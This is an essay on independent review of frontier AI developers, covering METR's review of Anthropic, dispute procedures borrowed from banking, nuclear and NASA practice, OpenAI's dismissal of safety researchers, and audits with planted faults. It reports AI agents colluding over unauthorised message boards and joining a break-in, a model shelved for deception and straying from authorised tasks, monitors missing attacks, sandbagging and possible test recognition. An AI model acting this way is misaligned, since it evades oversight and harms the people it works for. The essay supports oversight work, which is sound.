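The November review came out of METR's high-access assessment of Anthropic's research, for which METR staff also read a private version of the August report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

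*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the figures behind this disagreement. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". When an uncertain estimate is only 1.5% below a threshold, the company can't tell from it which side it is on. A reviewer would have needed the private figures to raise this objection.

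It also shows why a reviewer should agree with the developer at the start on which conclusion is key. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by the time its research doubles in speed, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. If the key conclusion is that catastrophic risk is low, an objection about the threshold does not refute it and so cannot be critical under METR's definitions. The same objection may well be critical if the key conclusion is that the company has not crossed the threshold. A developer should therefore list "the risk is low" and "we have not crossed the threshold" as separate conclusions, and the reviewer should grade each objection against both.

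## Settling disputes and deciding who can stop a release

A correct objection prevents harm only if someone with authority has to consider it and the release waits long enough for that person to act. Otherwise, the developer can receive a carefully graded list of objections and release the model anyway. Arthur Andersen's top management overruled its own experts' recommendations on Enron, and better evidence would not have helped those experts.

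### From advice to the power to delay

In the weakest arrangement, the reviewer only gives advice and the product team decides whether to follow it. This is quick, and the team may be more open with a reviewer who cannot block a release. But the arrangement fails when the team is under pressure to ship, which is also when the team is most likely to overlook a fault.

Requiring the team to answer each objection in writing goes a little further. The team can still reject every objection, but it has to give its reasons. An engineer who has to explain why it doesn't matter that her monitor missed 9 of 20 attacks may find that she can't. But she could also give a poor explanation, and under this arrangement nobody judges it.

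Escalating a dispute gives the decision to someone outside the group that builds and sells the model. This person has less reason to favour the launch but also knows less about the evidence, and may need a week or two to understand it. If the release goes ahead in the meantime, the decision could come too late.

The power to delay solves that problem, but it also holds up some safe releases. Suppose a developer makes 20 releases in a year and a reviewer delays four of them for two weeks each. If one of the four was dangerous and the other three were safe, the false alarms caused six weeks of delay in total. A permanent veto would have kept the three safe models off the market, so a developer can more easily grant a power to delay than a power to forbid.

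### Effective challenge in banks

Bank supervisors have thought about this problem for longer than AI developers have. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risk that a bank loses money by trusting a faulty mathematical model. They asked banks for "effective challenge", which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It depended on three conditions:

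- Incentives: challengers should be separate from the model's developers, and their pay and the bank's culture should reward criticism.
- Competence: they need the technical skill to find faults.
- Influence: they need explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers, so that somebody acts on what they find.

In January 2012, a JPMorgan Chase trading unit adopted a new model that halved the unit's measured risk. The bank's model reviewers lacked the influence to get a known problem fixed. Staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and the reviewers wanted the unit to automate this. They approved the model anyway, and the unit did not finish the work. One of the spreadsheets contained an error that made the risk look smaller. The unit's trades lost the bank about $6.2 billion that year, though the faulty model was only one of the causes.

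New guidance, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge but now lists expertise, independence, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that the new text gives banks less specific direction and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling these models novel and rapidly evolving.

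An AI developer can therefore borrow the idea but cannot point to a current banking rule that covers its systems. The older version of the guidance is more useful on incentives because it mentions pay and culture. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write in the new guidance that the quality of validation depends on rigour rather than on how a bank organises its risk management. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when someone other than the company being audited assigned and paid them. But the new guidance has a sensible rule for emergencies. A bank that must use a model before validation is complete should tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

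### Differing professional opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has had a formal procedure for dissent since 1980. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a "differing professional opinion" that describes the position, the employee's own view and the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change course. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who took no part in the original decision, including one from a list the employee suggests. The panel investigates and writes a report, and the manager then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official. Employees who object to a document that is still in draft can use a separate procedure called non-concurrence.

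The evidence that this works consists mostly of individual cases. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, began objecting to criteria that let reactors keep running with damaged steam generator tubes. In 2001 a subcommittee of the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety found merit in some of his concerns about how damaged tubes would behave in a severe accident, though it did not call for plants to stop using the criteria. About a decade after he first objected, the agency reopened a settled technical question and took up further research.

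Michael Peck had been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In July 2013, he argued that because of new information about nearby faults, the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that it could withstand the shaking. A panel disagreed, the responsible manager rejected his opinion in May 2014, and he lost his appeal that September. The plant ran throughout those 14 months. The absence of a large earthquake does not show whether the agency was right.

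The procedure guarantees an employee a hearing by people who didn't make the original decision. But the agency's managers choose most of the panel and make the final decision, and filing an opinion does not shut down a reactor. If a developer copied the procedure unchanged, it could release a model to a million people and conclude a year later that the critic had been right.

### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

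NASA's reform followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, when engineers were right to worry about damage but had too little influence over managers. On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam struck the shuttle's left wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The accident board found that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe.

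The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, be the only body able to waive them, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board insisted on direct funding because safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money, even though NASA had strengthened its safety organisation after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

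NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists. In 2006 it moved much of the authority to its field centres, and now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. A programme manager cannot waive a technical requirement without the responsible authority's agreement. NASA also has a formal dissent process, in which the two sides agree on the facts as far as they can and present the dispute jointly to the next level of management. If they still disagree, the dispute can go up to the head of the agency.

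Two shuttle flights show the system working, with different results. In November 2008, a valve that controls the flow of hydrogen lost a fragment during a launch. NASA had planned the next mission for 12 February 2009, but a long readiness review on 20 February ended without approval because engineers could not yet show that another broken valve would be harmless. They used the time to improve how they inspected the valves, and the shuttle flew on 15 March, about a month late.

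In June 2006, by contrast, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching Discovery because foam might come off parts of its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, so the danger was mainly to the vehicle. The two officials recorded their dissent but did not appeal. Discovery came back safely, but that is weak evidence about who was right, because even with a 1 in 50 chance of being lost, the shuttle would have returned 98% of the time.

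The system has also failed because nobody used it. In July 2013, the astronaut Luca Parmitano nearly drowned during a spacewalk when water collected in his helmet. The team had also found water in his helmet after a spacewalk a week earlier, but blamed a leaking drink bag and did not investigate further. A right to dissent doesn't help when everyone accepts the first plausible explanation, so a developer also needs someone whose job is to look for objections.

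| | NRC | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can object | Any employee | The technical authorities, and anyone on the team through formal dissent |
| When | Mostly after the agency has taken a position | Before launch |
| Who decides | A senior manager, then the top staff official on appeal | Successive levels of management, up to the head of the agency |
| During the dispute | The reactor usually keeps running | Other work may continue, but the launch needs a decision |
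| Main weakness | Slow, with no automatic pause | Depends on someone noticing the problem, and the head can overrule everyone |

A developer needs a way to handle disputes both before and after a model's release. NASA's system suits the release decision, because a release has a set date and is hard to reverse once customers depend on the product. The NRC's system suits doubts that arise later, such as when an employee discovers that a test the company relied on was faulty.

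### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can reject the recommendation. Leadership also appoints the group's members. The group therefore has good access to the person who decides, but it cannot delay a release on its own.

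At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee has the power to stop a release. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. This is close to what NASA's accident board wanted, except that the committee's members are part-time directors who depend on staff to tell them about disputes. If the advisory group votes five to two for release and the chief executive hears only the recommendation, the committee may never learn that two members dissented.

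Anthropic's management runs the company day to day. Under the structure proposed for its November 2026 share offering, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, would elect a majority of the board, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The seven founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

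Electing directors is a slow way to influence a release that management may decide in a few days. Anthropic's safety policy provides a faster way by creating points at which senior executives, the board and the trust can veto major advances in capability, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But the company can change the policy at any time. The trust could also have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when Anthropic published it. METR later reviewed the section on automated research by arrangement with the company, not at the trust's request. Because a request made only in a crisis looks like an accusation, a trust that wants an independent opinion would do better to commission one routinely.

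Internal deployment and public release both need a reviewer, and any right to delay should apply to both. A developer may use a new model internally for weeks before selling it, perhaps to write code for the next one. Anthropic's August report includes a section on its review process before internal deployment.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal test results stopped a release in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

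This is good evidence that a large developer will give up a planned launch because of its own safety tests. It helped that the company already had standards that the model failed, so people did not have to begin by arguing about whether deception matters. The company could also bear losing the launch, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by 19 November, when Mowshowitz mentioned it in *AI #195*.

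The case is weaker evidence about dissent, because management acted on the results. Reviewers need power most when management wants to go ahead, and a cancelled launch doesn't show what would have happened if it had. One case also can't show how often the company has released a model over an objection. To judge that, the board would need a list of every serious objection in the past year and what the company did about each. It should also ask why the successor passed, since a model can do better on the same tests by behaving better or by recognising the tests.

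### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

A standard is less useful when people cannot agree on whether a model has met it. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and the wording of that threshold leaves room for argument. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can reach it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. The second also requires that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend will likely lead to even greater acceleration.

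METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. By November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had crossed it. The philosopher Toby Ord doubted that progress had doubled in speed. According to Rodriguez, he argued that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this jump, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted.

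Some of the disagreement is about the baseline. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the doubling, so without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025. The current pace is double the old one but only about 1.7 times what Anthropic could expect today without AI. According to Zinner, the policy compares progress with both the pace expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress seen without it. People who accept all of METR's figures could therefore still disagree about the threshold.

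Anthropic gave its answer in documents for its share offering. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, it said the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the pace of the company's research. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

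Basing the decision on expectations is sensible, because test scores show an acceleration only after it has begun. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the scaling policy, had promised new safety steps along with the company's own analysis.

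It is also unclear what the decision obliges Anthropic to do. The policy contains plans for this stage, including closer monitoring of staff and models, but meeting the threshold does not automatically stop a release. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic had updated this threshold before its August report, but it declared the threshold met in November, which counts somewhat against his prediction. Still, the same management writes the threshold, decides when the company has crossed it and chooses the response. An independent decider should at least determine whether the threshold has been crossed.

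### An escalation procedure

The procedure below combines NASA's pause before a launch with the NRC's panel. It covers public releases, internal deployment and disputes about thresholds. The deadlines are suggestions, counted in working days from the objection.

1. Day 0: any internal reviewer or external evaluator files an objection of at most two pages. It names the disputed claim, the evidence, the harm that could follow and a result that would settle the matter. If the reviewer grades it as critical, the release pauses.
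2. Day 3: the product team answers in writing, either conceding the point or explaining why it disagrees.
3. Day 5: if they still disagree, the two sides write one page together, listing the facts they accept and the question that remains.
4. Day 10: three people who did not work on the model, one of them chosen by the reviewer, recommend what to do. They can ask for a short test.
5. Day 12: a decider, whom the company named before the review began, releases, restricts or delays the model and gives written reasons. This person should not be responsible for revenue or the launch date, and should have a deputy in case of illness or a conflict of interest.
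6. Day 14: the reviewer or the product team may appeal to the board's safety committee, which decides by day 19. The chief executive can argue the case but cannot end the pause. If the committee misses its deadline, the pause continues.

An unfounded objection can thus delay a release by just under four weeks at most, unless the committee is late. To discourage abuse, the decider can end the pause early if the panel unanimously finds the objection trivial. If a fault is already harming users, the decider can approve a repair at once for limited use, with extra monitoring, while the procedure continues.

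A reviewer who loses can attach a dissent of up to one page to the risk report. The developer may remove only the kinds of information listed in the review contract, and the board receives the full text. For the agent whose monitor missed 9 of 20 attacks, the dissent might read:

> "I would not release this agent. The monitor missed 9 of 20 attacks when I removed the agent's written reasoning. The decider accepts that figure but expects the agent to write down its plans in real use, as it did in 44 of the 50 staged attempts. The team designed those attempts, so we can't use them to predict how the agent will behave in real use."

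The decider replies beneath the objection with the reasons for going ahead, the restrictions on the release, and a date, perhaps 60 days later, for checking the agent's real transcripts against the reviewer's prediction. If the monitor has missed an attack by then, the objection goes straight back to step 5.

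## Protecting staff who criticise or speak to outside reviewers

A dispute procedure can only handle objections that somebody raises, and outside evaluators often need an employee to tell them where to look. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several of them said that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. The investigators could hardly have learned this from the transcripts they read, nearly all of which dated from 7 July or later. Another OpenAI researcher helped them check about 18.8 million records outside their dataset for further messages between agents, to confirm that there were none.

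Employees may stay silent if they can't tell cooperating with an evaluator from leaking. Nearly everything an engineer knows about an unreleased model is confidential. If her employer tells her both to help the evaluator and to protect confidential information, she is safest answering only what the evaluator asks.

Fear of dismissal does the most harm to the discovery of problems that few people know about. Suppose three people know about a failed test, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator has about a 66% chance of hearing about it. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to 27%. If ten people know about the test, the same cut lowers the evaluator's chance only from 97% to 65%.

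### METR's six days at OpenAI

The investigators visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until ten each night, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Their material grew from about 285 transcripts to about 1,300.

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the company's main technical contact for the investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, describes friction inside the company over the investigation's scope. Mia Glaese, a vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Korbak communicated with Ryan Greenblatt, the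 Redwood researcher on the team, on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

The report, published on 26 August, described how roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The agreed scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told reporters that the break-in was probably the more important incident for judging how serious the problem was.

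Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked. Concern for relations with developers affected their judgment calls, as it did in METR's Frontier Risk Report. Here, they were concerned that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after an incident.

### The dismissals of 1 October

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Later that month, its security staff called in Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had sent him Signal messages set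 to disappear.

About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Each of the three describes a different explanation from the company:

- Korbak says that he heard only in conversation, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
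- Balesni says that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had been promoting an agreement among developers to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

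All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

On 8 October, the three published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They wrote that the dismissals and the way the company had communicated them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models and maintain open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

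OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the full statement, which Financial Express reproduces, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns, said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and agreed that the industry should keep its models monitorable. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that their conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved Signal for such use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

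### What nobody outside can establish

OpenAI has not publicly said what information it believes the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policy forbade sharing it. It also has not said whether it found any link between the researchers and the article about Astra. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. This is a reasonable default, since publishing the details could expose trade secrets or harm the researchers further.

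An employer that discovers during a leak inquiry that an employee used disappearing messages has cause for concern, because it cannot check what the employee wrote. Korbak replies that setting messages to disappear is a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If the messages were innocent, their deletion also removed evidence that could have cleared him.

The public record therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI retaliated or whether the three leaked secrets. The dismissals could frighten other employees in either case, because staff saw the company dismiss its main contact with outside investigators and don't know which act to avoid. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that could test it. OpenAI could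 reduce the fear by publishing the rules it expects staff to follow, which it could do without discussing the three individuals.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, took up the case on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November. Their letter cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

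The terms OpenAI announced in November for its embedded assessors are unlikely to reassure anxious staff. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, though they can ask to speak to others. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee with a private concern would therefore have to let OpenAI know what it was, or at least that they had one.

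According to thezvi, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This rule is easier to defend than the approved list, because an employee may be mistaken and a good evaluator would look for other evidence anyway.

### David Robinson's complaint about culture

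David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) describes how he criticised the company's culture as "broken" and how OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

Robinson's complaint is about how the company works in general, so a clear rule about Signal or a longer list of approved contacts would not address it. His job gave him a good view of how safety evidence reached the public, but his essay is still one person's judgment. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September supports its claim that it sometimes slows down, though it does not show whether junior staff feel able to object.

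### Why employees keep quiet

Research in other workplaces suggests that employees often keep concerns to themselves, and that fear of dismissal is only one reason. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees in several industries. Thirty-four recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Twelve said they feared being seen in a bad light, ten thought speaking up would be useless, and nine feared retaliation.

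Aircraft crews train to speak up, and lives may depend on it. Yet in *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012), a survey of 1,751 crew members at a European airline, respondents reported speaking up in only about half of the situations where they thought it necessary. The survey relies on memory, and people may forget minor concerns they raised without trouble.

Retaliation is also common enough to justify some fear. In a 2010 Merit Systems Protection Board survey of more than 40,000 US federal employees, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had faced reprisals or threats of reprisal. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person was reportedly fired, quit under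 duress or was given significantly different duties. The 82% figure probably overstates the usual risk, because it comes from major public scandals and leaves out people who stayed anonymous.

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides better evidence that the cost of retaliation affects whether employees report problems. The study compared US states before and after increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Workers made more safety complaints to the federal workplace regulator after benefits rose. A safety researcher at an AI company, especially one who holds shares, has far more to lose than unemployment benefits could replace, but the same reasoning should apply.

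Protection alone isn't enough, however. In the federal survey, employees cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves. A developer that promises not to punish critics but never tells them what happened to their warnings will probably still receive few warnings.

Managers may also mistake a rise in complaints for a sign of a bad team. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that US companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements over the next three years. This doesn't prove that reporting prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may attract more reports.

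### What the law protects

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for stronger whistleblower protections. Until the previous month, OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. The signatories wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, according to Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees*. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that one of them, Jacob Hilton, said an employee who found the company breaking a commitment could turn only to the company itself.

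California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) meets part of this demand. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

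Developers may not retaliate against employees who make protected reports or forbid such reports by contract. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors.

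SB 53 does not protect staff who report problems to outside evaluators. An engineer is protected if she reports a dangerous fault to the attorney general, but not if she reports it to METR. The act also does not protect her for disclosing a smaller problem, such as a misleading test result, unless it amounts to a violation. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it too applies to reports of suspected legal violations made to public bodies or people inside the company.

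The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report breaches internally or to the authorities and, only under certain conditions, people who disclose them publicly.

In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect reports to regulators, Congress or a superior about violations of federal law, security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. It also does not include outside evaluators in its list of recipients, so even if it passes, the rules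 for talking to them will depend mainly on the developer.

### Rules a developer can adopt now

A developer can start with a written list of what employees may tell an evaluator. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by telling staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture. The list could look like this:

| Information | What the employee may do | Example |
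|---|---|---|
| Test results, incidents, known weaknesses and internal disagreements | Share without asking | An earlier run in which the monitor missed more attacks |
| Sensitive details that bear on a risk | Share on company premises or through an approved channel | How training rewarded the model's written reasoning |
| Listed exclusions | Withhold the content but say that it exists | Legal advice, customer data, details of architecture |
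| Anything not on the list | Ask a named contact, who answers within one working day | A draft proposal for an agreement with other developers |

The list should include the approved messaging tools and whether staff may use disappearing messages. When a manager authorises an exception, as Balesni says happened to him, the manager and the staff member should both keep a written copy.

The named contacts need particular protection because their job is to have the conversations that leak investigators would find suspicious. If they communicate with the evaluator through a logged channel, the log can be used to clear them. But they would be less frank if their managers could read the log at will, so someone outside the safety, security and product teams should hold it and open it only after a written allegation.

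Private interviews should stay out of that log, and the evaluator should not tell the company whom it interviewed. Interviewing more people than necessary also helps. If an evaluator talks to two engineers and then asks for the records of an unfavourable test run, their manager can easily guess who mentioned it. Guessing is much harder if the evaluator talked to 15. The evaluator can use what it hears to request records, and then publish what the records show. This addresses OpenAI's concern about unconfirmed claims without requiring an employee to be named.

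An employee whose manager forbids a disclosure should be able to appeal to someone outside that chain of command, such as a member of the board's safety committee, and get an answer within five working days. The appeal route has to be confidential. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigation that preceded Sam Altman's return to OpenAI's board in 2024.

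Finally, the people who investigate an alleged breach should not decide the punishment, and neither should a manager whose work the employee has criticised. The developer can suspend access to secrets the same day if it suspects a leak, while continuing to pay the employee. It should then send a written allegation. For an imaginary engineer, it might read:

> "On 14 August you sent an evaluator a diagram of the model's memory through a personal messaging account. Item 7 of the sharing list excludes that diagram, and item 12 excludes that account. You may see the evidence and have five working days to reply. A member of the board's safety committee will then decide."

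The engineer can answer this by showing, for example, that the diagram was already public or that a manager had approved it. If she broke the rule by mistake, the decider can order training or a warning and reserve dismissal for deliberate or repeated breaches. If investigators need to examine a personal phone, an independent specialist can search only the relevant conversation, so the company doesn't see her messages to a lawyer or regulator.

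A developer determined to remove a critic could still invent another reason. To make that harder, the review contract can require the developer to tell its board's safety committee before dismissing anyone who has worked with the evaluator in the past year. The committee should hear from both the employee and the developer, and the developer should publish the number of such dismissals each year, without names.

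## Testing whether the review finds what it should

An evaluator with good access, a fair contract and frank informants can still miss a serious fault, and its report will then look much like a report on a sound system. Readers can judge what a clean report is worth only if they know how often the evaluator catches faults that are there.

Suppose one in five of the models that developers submit for review has a serious fault, and the evaluator never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator catches 90% of these faults, a model with a clean report has about a 2% chance of having a serious fault. If it catches half, the chance is 11%. If it catches 17%, the chance is also about 17%, barely below the 20% that readers would assume without a review.

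To measure directly what share of the faults a review finds, someone has to know where the faults are. The number of objections, cordial relations and satisfied participants are not enough to determine that share, because a careless or lenient review can produce all of them.

### Exercises with planted faults

One way to test a review is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the reviewers find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the programs that grade models in training. They then asked four teams, who knew nothing about this objective, to investigate the model. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. This is evidence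 for giving reviewers the greater access, but only one team went without it, so the difference could also be due to skill or luck.

All four teams examined a faulty model, so the exercise could not show how often auditors accuse a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) added harmless decoys. One group of researchers prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could have. The other three performed as well as they could but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A second group had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones, so it classified only one of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

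With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the second group got two of the five right. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer brought out its full ability, but the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. A developer may therefore find it easier to remove sandbagging than to prove it was there. Taylor and colleagues used only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate.

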